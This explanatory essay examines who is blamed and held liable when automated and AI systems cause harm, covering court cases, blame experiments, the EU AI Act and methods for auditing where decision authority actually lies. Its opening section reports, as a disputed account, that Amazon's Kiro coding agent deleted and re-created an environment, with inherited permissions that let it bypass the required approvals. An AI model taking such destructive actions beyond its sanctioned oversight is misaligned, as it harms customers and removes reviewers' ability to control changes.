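### Amazon's coding agent

In 2026 Amazon and the Financial Times disagreed about what had caused an interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business. The newspaper cited four unnamed people in reporting a 13-hour interruption in mid-December 2025, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. Its sources said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, handle a problem without intervening. The agent reportedly chose to delete and re-create the environment it was working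 on, according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. It argued that a misconfigured role, or set of account permissions, could have caused the same problem with any tool or with none. TechRadar noted that the internal report that would settle the details has not been published.

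Cord Cutters News' *Amazon Reportedly Blames Humans for AI-Made Code That Broke Amazon’s AWS*, a less authoritative summary of the newspaper's story, says significant changes normally needed approval from several people. Kiro inherited the permissions of the engineer overseeing it, which were wider than intended, so it could delete the environment without triggering the approvals. If that is right, the engineer and the agent had enough access to bypass the reviewers who had authority over the change, and those reviewers never saw the proposal.

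| Possible fault | Argument for it | Argument against it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | It reportedly chose a drastic remedy | A person with the same permissions could have done the same |
| The engineers using it | They reportedly let it act without intervening | The approval process should have stopped them from acting alone |
| The access settings | Narrower permissions would have blocked the deletion or sent it for approval | They do not explain why the agent chose to delete anything |

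Amazon's argument about permissions is strong because a control that depends on every user choosing well is a poor control. Gizmodo's *Amazon Reportedly Pins the Blame for AI-Caused Outage on Humans* accepted that a person could have made the same mistake but pointed out that an AI agent had made it. Amazon's and Gizmodo's points can both be true, since changing either the settings or the agent's choice would have prevented the interruption. Showing whether the agent made the mistake more likely would require data on how often engineers and agents with the same permissions delete an environment.

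Amazon is responsible to its customers whichever explanation is correct, because it made the agent, employed the engineers and ran the access system. Within the company, the explanation determines who has to change something. Amazon also sells Kiro, so it has a commercial reason to prefer an explanation that doesn't blame the product. Managers had encouraged its use by setting a target of 80% weekly use and tracking adoption closely, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. The engineers' choice to use an agent was therefore not entirely their own.

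In a separate dispute over outages on its shopping site, Amazon said that only one recent incident had involved AI tools and that its cause was unrelated to AI. It added that its systems had allowed a user's error "to have broader impact than it should have". Its systems may have done the same in the December interruption. "User error" could refer to the engineer who let Kiro proceed or to whoever gave that engineer's role such wide permissions. Whoever set the permissions would have decided which of Kiro's actions needed approval, perhaps without ever having used it.

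## Who is blamed and who is liable after harm

Those blamed or held liable for harm are not always those who had the power to decide. Amazon, for example, attributed its December interruption to user error, which put the fault on the people closest to the agent.

### Blaming the nearest operator

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes a *moral crumple zone* as a person with limited control over an automated system who absorbs the blame when it fails, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

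One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of how much was left, so the operators inferred it from the level in another tank, concluded there was too much water and shut off the backup pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted. Within two weeks, a newspaper ran a front-page headline blaming human error. Managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident, and engineers had designed the control room, but early coverage focused on the operators.

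Certification rules can have the same effect. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the crew put the aircraft into a stall. All 228 people on board died. Elish points out that regulators certify an autopilot on the assumption that a pilot will take over when it disconnects. By that standard the autopilot had worked, so only the pilots could have failed. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and was beginning to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

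Elish also discusses the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Uber's software failed to recognise the woman crossing with her bicycle, and the company had disabled the car's own automatic braking. The local police chief soon said that Uber would probably not be at fault. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, and in 2023 the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but they also criticised Uber's safety procedures. Nobody faced a criminal charge over those procedures.

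Operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and the lawsuits went to its manufacturer. Elish suggests this was because the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found a software error, and because the technicians' only sign that anything was wrong was patients' pain. On this reasoning, operators are most likely to be blamed when the news breaks quickly and they had some warning. At the insurer, the investigator who held up the flood claim had a file to read and a customer on the phone, unlike the data scientist who chose the cut-off.

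Elish chose her cases to illustrate an idea and studied public perceptions, not court judgments, so they cannot show how often the nearest operator is blamed. But *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023) gives a practical reason to expect the same in court, where the nearest operator is often the easiest person to sue.

### When nobody seems to have had control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, worried that when a learning machine causes harm, there might be nobody it would be just to blame. He starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. An operating manual passes control from the manufacturer to the user, because it describes what the machine will do. Someone who burns down a house with a candle that works normally is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible. A machine that keeps learning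 after delivery upsets this arrangement, because the manufacturer can no longer predict its behaviour and the manual cannot describe it.

Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns an office tower's traffic patterns. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. Matthias argues that the manufacturer could not have foreseen this and so cannot justly be held responsible. He thinks society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or face a *responsibility gap*.

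Another of Matthias's examples, software that looks for lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist, weakens the argument. Its programmers made missed cancers very unlikely by accepting more false alarms, and Matthias concludes that they cannot justly be blamed for those false alarms. But preferring one kind of error to another is a decision, like the insurer's cut-off, and programmers can be asked to defend it even if they did not foresee any particular diagnosis. Medsker and Virmani (2026) argue similarly in *The accountability vacuum* that when an AI agent deletes a database, people chose its permissions, its training and its deployment.

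That narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because a system may still learn something harmful that no reasonable test would have revealed. Blaming the builder for carelessness would then be unfair, but someone could still have to pay compensation, because legal liability does not have to depend on fault.

### How people divide the blame

People readily blame a builder if somebody tells them about one. In an experiment by Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, 159 British and American adults read about an AI that hacked hundreds of bank accounts. In one version, the user had only asked it to "generate money quickly" and the AI chose the method, while its developer had skimped on security tests. In the other, the user ordered the hacking, and the developer had released the AI despite finding that it could suggest attacks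 on banks. Participants rated each party's blame separately from 0 to 100, so the scores need not add up to 100:

| | AI chose to hack | User ordered the hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | 82 | 78 |
| AI | 68 | 49 |
| User | 36 | 88 |

In an earlier study in the series, the story in which the AI chose to hack did not mention the developer, and the user scored 50. Adding the developer cut the user's score to 36 but did not significantly change the AI's. The developer had behaved badly in both versions, so the experiment did not test how people judge a careful one, and it included no organisation like the insurer between the developer and the victims.

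In *Blaming Humans and Machines*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) asked 1,153 people in three studies about harmful decisions by AI. Participants blamed both the developers and the users heavily. A simple explanation from the AI made no difference to blame unless it was clearly discriminatory, in which case people blamed the developers and users more, but not the AI. An organisation therefore probably can't shift blame on to the system, or away from it, by explaining its decisions.

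The evidence on human reviewers fits the crumple zone less well. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, Liu and Li (2026) had 300 adults read about a legal recommendation that gave too little weight to mitigating evidence. Participants rated the human reviewer's responsibility at 5.56 out of 7 when the AI had only searched documents, 4.44 when it drafted a recommendation that the reviewer could change, and 3.87 when it did most of the analysis and the reviewer mainly checked for procedural errors. The AI's score rose from 1.99 to 4.76. So observers hold a reviewer less responsible when they know the reviewer did little, whereas the newspaper readers in Elish's cases often did not know how little the human had done. Liu and Li did not ask about the developer's responsibility, and they lack a complete record of why they excluded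 18 of the 318 people they recruited.

An AI cannot pay compensation, so a court has to assign its share of the fault to someone else. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, tested who receives it. They asked 199 Americans to act as jurors and divide fault for accidents involving generative AI among the victim, the user, the company behind the AI and the AI itself. About 36% gave the AI some of the fault at least once. The researchers then told everyone that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again without it.

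In one scenario an AI leaked an author's manuscript. Three jurors first gave 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they reallocated the AI's share in different ways. If the victim's loss were $100,000 and each party bore its own share, the results would be:

| | Victim's fault | Company's fault | User's fault | Victim can recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
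| Company takes the AI's whole share | 10% | 55% | 35% | $90,000 |
| Everyone takes a proportionate part | 12% | 47% | 41% | $88,000 |
| Juror turns against the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $75,000 |

The third juror assigned the company less fault after its own product was removed from the list, which was the only change. In 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%), some of the AI's share moved to the victim or the user. If spreading the share proportionately counts as neutral, the figure is 26 of 95 (27%).

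These jurors worked alone and online, without deliberating as real juries do. The researchers also treated the company that made the AI and the one that deployed it as a single party, reasoning that the two can divide the cost by contract. The experiment therefore shows how a builder's product can increase the share of blame jurors place on a victim, but not how they would choose between an insurer and its software supplier.

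Fear of blame can also discourage reviewers from disagreeing with an AI. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 1,202 American adults to judge a doctor whose cancer patient had come to harm. When the AI had recommended the standard dose, participants rated the doctor's decision 5.45 out of 7 for reasonableness if the doctor accepted the advice and 4.74 if the doctor rejected it. When the AI had recommended a non-standard dose, accepting and rejecting the advice were rated about the same. German doctors, who advise courts in such cases, also preferred a doctor who had accepted standard advice. A reviewer at the insurer who overrules a routine recommendation may also be judged more harshly, and fear of this adds to the pressures that already weaken human review.

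### The airline and its chatbot

Courts have so far focused less on builders than the participants in these experiments did. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that a customer could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. Air Canada refused him a refund because its policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after the journey.

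The case, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, went to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its agents or representatives told customers, including the chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this to mean the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called that "a remarkable submission". He ruled in February 2024 that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages, and the airline said it would comply.

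The ruling does not bind other courts and the sum was small, but it is a clear example of a deployer being held liable for a builder's work. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked, and Moffatt did not need any to win. Whether a software supplier had caused the mistake was a matter for the airline and that supplier. If the flooded customer sued the insurer's smaller rival, the rival's claims director could expect the same outcome.

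### A supplier sued as the employers' agent

In *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in a federal court in California in 2023, Derek Mobley directly sued the supplier of software that companies use to handle job applications, alleging that its screening discriminated by race, age and disability. Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through the software and was rejected every time, once at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after applying.

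Workday replied that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. But US discrimination law also covers an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the claim go ahead on that basis. She reasoned that if Mobley's account was right, Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others, so employers had handed it a traditional part of hiring. She wrote that treating software decision-makers differently from human ones could "gut anti-discrimination laws in the modern era". She rejected Mobley's alternative argument that Workday was an employment agency.

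In May 2025 she gave the age claim preliminary approval as a collective action, which lets other applicants aged 40 and over join. Workday had told the court that employers rejected about 1.1 billion applications through its software during the period at issue. Neither ruling decides whether the software discriminated. Workday denies that it did and says its customers control the hiring decisions.

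The rulings matter because the judge looked at what the software did rather than who was formally the employer. If Mobley's argument succeeds at trial, a supplier that takes over a decision can become liable for it. Its customers would remain liable too, since an employer does not escape discrimination law by appointing an agent.

### Michigan's fraud software

The people whom Michigan wrongly accused of benefit fraud also tried to hold the system's builders responsible. From October 2013 to August 2015, a system called MiDAS decided many cases for the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency without human involvement. Like Robodebt, it averaged people's earnings and flagged any mismatch with what they had declared. It sent the people it flagged a questionnaire, and if they did not reply within ten days, it could automatically find that they had committed fraud. The penalty was four times the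 alleged overpayment. The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated fraud findings and reversed about 93% of them.

In *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, several claimants sued agency officials and three contractors that had worked on the system (Fast Enterprises, SAS and CSG Government Solutions), arguing that the defendants had taken their property without a fair hearing. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2019 that this claim could go ahead against the officials. In 2023 the same court upheld judgment for the remaining defendants, including contractors. Claims of this kind generally require proof of what each defendant did, so the problem of many hands can protect builders.

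The state instead agreed to pay $20 million in a settlement. It did so after Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2022, in the separate class action *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency*, that people could seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights. Claimants had lost wages and tax refunds to the agency because of the error, and some had gone bankrupt. They waited years for compensation.

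### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act divides duties in advance instead of waiting for harm. Its *provider* is an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into use under its own name. This is roughly the developer, so an insurer that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. Most of the duties apply to "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and the award of public benefits:

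| Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|
| Assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life | Follow the provider's instructions |
| Check the quality of the training data | Check the input data, where it controls them |
| Design the system so that people can oversee it | Appoint competent, trained overseers with the authority to act |
| Document the system and make it keep logs | Keep the logs for at least six months |
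| Correct faults and report serious incidents | Monitor the system, and warn the provider and stop using it if it becomes dangerous |

Either the builder or the deployer can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For many high-risk uses, a person affected by a decision can also ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. The organisation that dealt with the person therefore still has to answer to them, as in *Moffatt*, and the builder has to supply the documentation needed to do so.

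Under Article 25, a deployer becomes the provider if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- substantially modifies a high-risk system
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk

Suppose the insurer's smaller rival also sells life insurance. The fraud model it bought would probably escape most of these duties, because the Act does not list fraud checks on home insurance claims as high-risk. The Act does list pricing life insurance, so if the rival's staff began using the fraud score to set those prices, the rival would become the provider. It would then have to document and test a model it had never built. The software company would have to provide information to help, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Under the article, a deployer cannot blame a builder for a use the builder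 never intended. A company could also become a provider unexpectedly if its staff change a system's purpose without telling anyone.

The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, organisations can prepare for the division of duties described above, but regulators cannot enforce it. Medsker and Virmani describe the delay as a retreat by regulators just as companies were putting AI agents to work. The Act's bans on certain practices have applied since February 2025, and its rules for developers of general-purpose models since August 2025.

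### Paying for defective software in Europe

The Act provides for fines, not compensation. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make it easier for victims to prove that someone's fault caused their loss, but withdrew it. Victims can still seek compensation under national law and the new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026.

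The directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether a customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Free open-source software is exempt if its makers supply it outside commercial activity. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. The manufacturer remains responsible for defects caused by its own updates or by its failure to supply security updates. Anyone else who substantially modifies the product takes on a manufacturer's liability.

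This partly fills Matthias's gap. A court judging whether a product is defective must consider its ability to go on learning, so a manufacturer cannot escape liability merely by showing that the machine taught itself. It can still do so by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove that defence.

But the directive covers only death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of private data. Matthias also imagined a robot dog that learns to gallop and injures a child, whose family could claim from the manufacturer. The executive who missed the meeting could not claim, because that loss was purely financial. The flooded customer could not claim for eight weeks without an insurance payment, nor could a job applicant claim for discrimination. The directive moves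 liability to builders for physical harm but leaves out most of the harm that automated decisions about money, work and benefits cause.

### US states

No American state has made AI developers strictly liable for their products, according to Nguyen and colleagues' survey of the law. Colorado came closest to a general law on AI decisions. Its 2024 act would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the state postponed it and then replaced it in 2026. Under the new law, when someone sues for discrimination over an important decision that an automated system materially influenced, the court determines the relative fault of the developer and the deployer.

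Making each party pay only for its own share of the fault comes closer than the other rules to matching payment to contribution, but it can leave victims without full compensation. Suppose a court puts 70% of the fault on an employer and 30% on its software supplier, the loss is $100,000 and the employer is bankrupt. The victim would get only $30,000. Under *joint and several liability*, which the EU directive uses when several companies are liable for the same damage, the victim could collect the whole $100,000 from the supplier, which would then have to pursue the employer for its share. Nguyen and colleagues recommend that rule for careless developers, deployers and users of generative AI because it stops the victim from bearing the user's unpaid share. It would not help when jurors shift the AI's blame to the victim.

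Other states have narrower rules. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI from arguing that it caused the harm autonomously. That would defeat Air Canada's argument, though a defendant can still dispute causation or argue that someone else was at fault. California's employment regulations also treat a company that screens applicants on an employer's behalf as the employer's agent, which supports the reasoning in *Mobley*. Illinois prohibits employers from using AI in hiring in a way that has a discriminatory effect.

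In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so some of these laws may not last. Meanwhile, a supplier selling the same hiring software in Colorado, California and Illinois can face three different rules on who is responsible.

### Who ends up responsible

Responsibility moves to the builder most clearly when a defective product injures somebody in Europe. The same may happen in American hiring if Mobley wins, though the employer would share the responsibility. Public opinion also turns against a developer once people learn that it cut corners. In each case, somebody has to identify the builder and show what it did or made, which the flooded customer cannot easily do.

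The deployer usually remains responsible for financial loss. Air Canada and the state of Michigan both paid, and neither court needed to settle how much of the decision had passed to a software company. The insurer, whose builders are its own employees, would also be responsible, because an employer generally pays for mistakes its staff make at work. This is simple for customers and gives deployers a reason to supervise their suppliers. But it puts little direct pressure on the builder unless the deployer knows enough to claim the money back or can change the builder's work.

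People with little control over a system suffer most before a court hears the case, or when no court does. The operators at Three Mile Island took the early blame, Michigan's claimants had to repay money they did not owe, and British subpostmasters went to prison because of Horizon's errors. None of them had decided how the system worked or had any way to examine that decision, and some were customers or contractors of the organisation that made it.

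## How to detect that decisions have moved

Courts work out who controlled a system after someone has been harmed. An organisation can find out earlier by comparing the authority its documents describe with the authority people actually use. The fictional insurer's board could order such an audit after the complaint about the flooded house.

The auditor should come from outside the data team and have direct read-only access to its records. Otherwise the team would choose which records the auditor sees.

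### Comparing paper with practice

The audit starts with a list of the questions that the system settles. The auditor goes through the fraud model's settings, rules and prompts, and turns each choice into a question that someone without technical training could answer. Beside it the auditor writes the owner whom company policy names:

| Question | Where the software settles it | Named owner |
|---|---|---|
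| How suspicious must a claim look before the company holds back payment? | The cut-off | Claims director |
| Which suspicious claims go through anyway? | The data team's exception rules, and claims it clears by hand | Claims director |
| What counts as fraud? | The labels on the past claims used for training | Claims director |
| What happens if a customer doesn't reply? | The instruction for day 29 | Head of customer service |
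| Which personal data may affect the score? | The list of inputs | Head of compliance |

Decision rules written into prompts are easy to miss. Hydari and Muzaffar (2026), in *Redrawing the AI Map*, use "rule debt" for the work that piles up when decision rules move from managed software into instructions for AI agents. Such rules have no formal owner, version history or test record, so an auditor who asks only for the register of rules won't find them. If no document names an owner for a question, the auditor should leave the box empty, because the missing owner is a finding and a guess would hide it.

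The auditor should next draw a random sample of real changes and exceptions from the software's own history, since the register of approvals contains only what somebody reported. Suppose the history has about 600 entries for the past year, from new cut-offs to single claims that the data team cleared by hand, and the auditor picks 40. For each, the auditor finds out who proposed it, who could have refused it, who explained it to the people affected and who could reverse it.

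One entry is the move from 80 to 79 in June, which a data scientist proposed. Nobody outside the data team knew about it, so nobody else could have refused it. When the complaints staff asked why customers were waiting longer, the team explained. The claims director had the right to reverse the change but would have needed the team to carry it out. The director's signature is on the form, dated three weeks later, but the data team made the decision.

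Who proposed a change matters least, since an owner can make a real decision about somebody else's proposal. The chance to refuse matters most. Sorted that way, the 40 entries (the figures are invented) look like this:

| What the auditor found | Entries |
|---|---|
| The owner examined the change and signed before it took effect | 9 |
| The owner signed beforehand without examining it | 5 |
| The owner signed after it took effect | 10 |
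| No signature, but the director's written note let the team make the change | 6 |
| No signature and no written permission | 10 |

The named owner decided 9 of the 40, or 22.5%. A different random sample would have given a somewhat different figure, and the Wilson interval estimates how far off this one might be. For a share p in a sample of n, the interval is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

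where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0.225 and n = 40, it runs from about 12% to 38%. So even on the most favourable reading, the owners made well under half of the decisions that policy gives them. Someone who counted signatures would have reported 24 out of 40, or 60%.

The six changes covered by the director's note were delegated, and the company has no reason to worry about them. In the other 25, decisions moved without anyone choosing to move them.

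The sample gives clearing one claim the same weight as setting a new cut-off that affects thousands, so the auditor should also check every change to the cut-off. The software's history records only changes that went live, so it omits any proposals the director refused. Those refusals are decisions too, and the auditor has to look for them in emails and meeting notes, or the audit will understate the owner's power.

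### Telling a decision from a signature

The Center for Audit Quality (2019), an American body for the auditing profession, advises auditors of company accounts to examine what a reviewer did to find and investigate anything unexpected, and what the reviewer concluded. A sign-off alone, it says, gives little or no evidence that the review worked.

At the insurer, the auditor first compares the time of each signature with the time the software recorded the change. Dates typed on a form are no use for this because anyone can backdate them. This step removes ten of the 24 signatures. For the remaining 14, the auditor checks what the owner received, whether it included an alternative, and whether the owner asked anything or sent the proposal back. The director had signed five of them within four minutes one Friday afternoon, without opening the attachments. But an owner can also read a proposal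 carefully and approve it without comment, so the auditor should ask about silent approvals before dismissing them, for example by asking what would have led the owner to refuse.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, found the same gap in recruitment. It examined the practices of more than 30 employers and published its findings on 31 March 2026, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Most employers thought their software only supported decisions, because hiring managers reviewed the scores and chose the candidates. But evidence in the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* suggested that managers focused on high-scoring candidates and were unlikely to look at low-scoring ones, so in practice the software rejected people by itself.

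An audit of only the candidates those employers hired would have shown careful human judgement, because successful applicants did receive it. The insurer's auditor should therefore sample both paid and held-back claims, and report the results for each separately.

The ICO asks whether a person with the authority, discretion and competence to change a decision can influence it before it takes effect. It does not count the people who design or configure the scoring, because they do that work before any particular applicant appears. A claims director who carefully chose the cut-off has still not reviewed an individual customer's flood claim. The company needs to know who sets the general rule and who decides each case, because the answers can differ.

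### Override rates

How often reviewers overrule the system is the easiest figure to collect and among the hardest to read. Suppose the model's recommendation is wrong with probability p, a reviewer catches a share c of the wrong ones, and the reviewer mistakenly overrules a share f of the right ones. The override rate is then pc + (1 − p)f. Three very different reviewers can produce the same rate on 1,000 claims:

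| | Wrong recommendations | Errors caught | Right recommendations overruled | Override rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer, good model | 10 | 9 | 0 | 0.9% | 1 |
| Inattentive reviewer, poor model | 100 | 9 | 0 | 0.9% | 91 |
| Confused reviewer, poor model | 100 | 0 | 9 | 0.9% | 100 |

The override rate is informative only when compared with the model's actual error rate, which someone has to measure separately. The insurer could ask an experienced investigator to decide a random sample of claims using only the files, before seeing the scores. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write and test, recommends tracking the two rates together. It adds that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing its decisions, even if the documented process includes a review.

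That rule works only over a long enough run of cases. If the model is wrong on 5% of claims and a careful reviewer catches 90% of the errors, the reviewer overrules 4.5% of recommendations. The chance of 20 agreements in a row is then 0.955 to the 20th power, or about 40%, so a run that short is no reason to suspect anyone. The chance of 200 in a row is about 1 in 10,000. The ICO advised in 2019 that when reviewers routinely agree with a system and cannot show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated (Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making*).

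A high override rate can mislead too. LSI points out that a rising rate may mean that the model is getting worse or that staff don't trust it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends reading a sample of cases alongside the rate, the reasons and the time spent, since frequent correction is not necessarily good oversight. Setting a target would make the rate useless. If the insurer's managers demanded overrides on 3% of claims, reviewers would find 3% to overrule, probably those that took the least effort.

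### Planted errors

An auditor who plants errors knows how many there are to find. Suppose the auditor copies 50 old claims and attaches a wrong recommendation to each, made to look like the model's. Half recommend paying a claim with a forged invoice, and half recommend withholding payment on a plainly genuine one. The auditor puts the copies in the reviewers' normal queue and blocks any payment on them. Because they are copies of old claims, no real customer has to wait.

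The reviewers catch 6 of the 50 planted errors, or 12%, with a Wilson interval of about 6% to 24%. If the model is wrong on 500 of the week's 10,000 claims, and the planted errors resemble its real ones, then about 440 errors a week take effect despite the review, with a range of 380 to 470. In nearly all of those cases, the model's recommendation determined the outcome.

The calculation depends heavily on how closely the planted mistakes resemble real ones. A forged invoice with the wrong year is easier to spot than most real mistakes, and an auditor who wants to embarrass the reviewers can invent errors that nobody would find. Copying mistakes that customers' complaints exposed is a fair compromise, though it leaves out the mistakes that nobody noticed.

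Reviewers also talk to each other, so once one of them finds a planted claim, they will all read more carefully for a week or two, and the catch rate will be higher than usual. The auditor can plant one claim a week for a year and tell reviewers in advance that this will happen, but not when. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends planted faults partly because they give reviewers practice at checking. The test may therefore improve the reviewers, so a team that isn't tested will probably have a lower catch rate than the one measured.

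A low detection rate does not show why reviewers missed the errors. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests also testing them without the machine. Suppose the same people get 50 comparable files with no machine score and ten minutes for each, and they find 40 of the errors, or 80% (67% to 89%). They have the skill, so the problem is their working conditions, either the 43 seconds or the score on the screen. The auditor would have to change one at a time to find out which.

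*Human review*, part of the ICO's guide to auditing AI, lists "mystery shopping" as an option for organisations to consider. In this test, reviewers receive deliberately misleading information. The ICO also expects organisations to log every override with the reason.

### Asking the owner to explain

The auditor can learn a good deal in an hour with the claims director, provided the data team is not in the room. The questions should be about consequences:

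- What is the cut-off today, and when did it last change?
- If it fell by five points, how many more customers would wait each week?
- What did you turn down when you agreed to this number?

A director doesn't need statistics to explain a fraud cut-off, which depends on how bad a false alarm is compared with a missed fraud. A director who says "about 200 more people would wait, and I thought that was too many" owns the decision, while one who says "the team has looked at it very carefully" probably doesn't.

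Some directors will fail the test for a good reason. If the director answers, "I let the team set it, as long as referrals stay between 250 and 400, and I read their report every month", the auditor should check that the note and the reports exist. If they do, the director has delegated the decision and doesn't need to know Tuesday's number.

A director can also pass undeservedly by memorizing the team's briefing, so the auditor should include a case that no briefing covers, such as a flooded house that scores 78 and belongs to a customer with three earlier flood claims. Asking the data team the same questions separately also helps. If the director and the team give different reasons for the same cut-off, at least one of them is describing a decision that somebody else made. If neither can explain a rule, as with rule 23 and its forgotten water main, the reason for it has been lost.

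LSI proposes a related test for a whole organisation. If an AI-enabled decision caused harm tomorrow, could the organisation explain within days what had happened, who owned which part and what evidence they had used? An organisation can pass this test even if its formal owner fails the first one, because the builder can supply the answers.

### Who gets the first call

When something goes wrong, people ring whoever they think can fix it. The auditor can check the phone records and messages from, say, the last 20 incidents to see whom the staff contacted first. If they contacted the data team first in 17 of them, that would suggest decisions have moved to that team.

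If people call the data team first when a model fails, that shows little by itself, because the team can read the logs and is the sensible first call for a diagnosis. If the team found the fault, told the director and waited for the director to decide whether to stop the model, authority stayed where the policy puts it. But if in 11 of the 17 cases the team had already released payments or changed a rule by the time the director found out, the team was deciding as well as diagnosing.

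An incident at night can make the shift look larger than it is, because the person on duty may have to act within minutes. Many organisations authorise duty staff in writing to do this. So the auditor should check who decided the next morning whether to keep the emergency change.

### Inferring owners from activity records

Large software firms have too many files and databases to interview everyone who works on them, so some estimate ownership from what people do. *Ownership at Large* (Ahlgren, Berezin and colleagues, 2020) describes Ownesty, a system Facebook used for this. Ownesty collected signals from activity logs, such as who had administered a database and when, and used machine learning to rank the people or teams best placed to own each asset, such as a file or data table. It could then compare the most likely owner with the one Facebook had on record.

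People accepted or rejected the owners the system suggested, and each answer updated the record and became training data for the next round. The engineers preferred simple models, such as small decision trees, because staff had to understand why the system picked them. An explanation might be that a person would have been the suggested owner if they had edited the file in the last two days. For one type of scheduled data process, with about 100,000 assets, owners changed about 10,000 times in four months. The paper gives no figures for how often the suggestions were right.

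Ahlgren and colleagues define an owner as the people who take responsibility for an asset, and note that the owner may differ by purpose, for instance between reviewing code and responding to incidents. Activity logs contain evidence of who works on something, but not of who should answer for it. At the insurer, a system that inferred ownership from these logs would name a data scientist as the owner of the cut-off, because the claims director has never opened the settings file. The mismatch with the company's register is a good warning sign of drift. But if the company updated its register to match, it would make the drift official without anyone deciding to move responsibility.

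Later work has the same limit, even where its accuracy is much better documented. In *Agentic Attribution of Cloud Resource Ownership*, Gilat, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to find the people behind 100 cloud computing resources at one organisation, from work tickets, code history, audit logs and staff directories. They compared their system with a general-purpose agent that had no knowledge of the organisation. Of the owners found by either system, with stronger links weighted more heavily, theirs found 92% and the general agent found 55%. Both did well when a name appeared on the resource itself, and the difference came from people who had built or changed something without putting their name on it.

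Shared accounts and automatic processes hide who is behind a change, so Gilat and colleagues' system traces an automatic change back to the ticket or code that caused it. But they deliberately treat creating, changing, operating and being responsible for a resource alike. That suits a security team that needs somebody to fix a fault today, but an auditor of decision rights has to separate those roles. The organisation also had no register of declared owners to compare with, so the study doesn't show how often ownership on paper differed from ownership in practice.

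One study of open-source software measured how often the declared owners of code handle proposed changes. A GitHub project can include a file that names the owners of particular parts of the code, and GitHub then automatically asks them to review changes there. *Automated Code Review Assignments* (Lulla, Kula and Treude, 2025) examined 844,492 proposed changes, called pull requests, in projects with such a file. A declared owner reviewed, approved or merged only 19% of them. But many of those changes touched no file with a declared owner, so this figure understates how involved owners were in changes to their own code. Among changes that did touch an owned file, owners merged between 19% and 23%, depending on how much of the project the ownership file covered.

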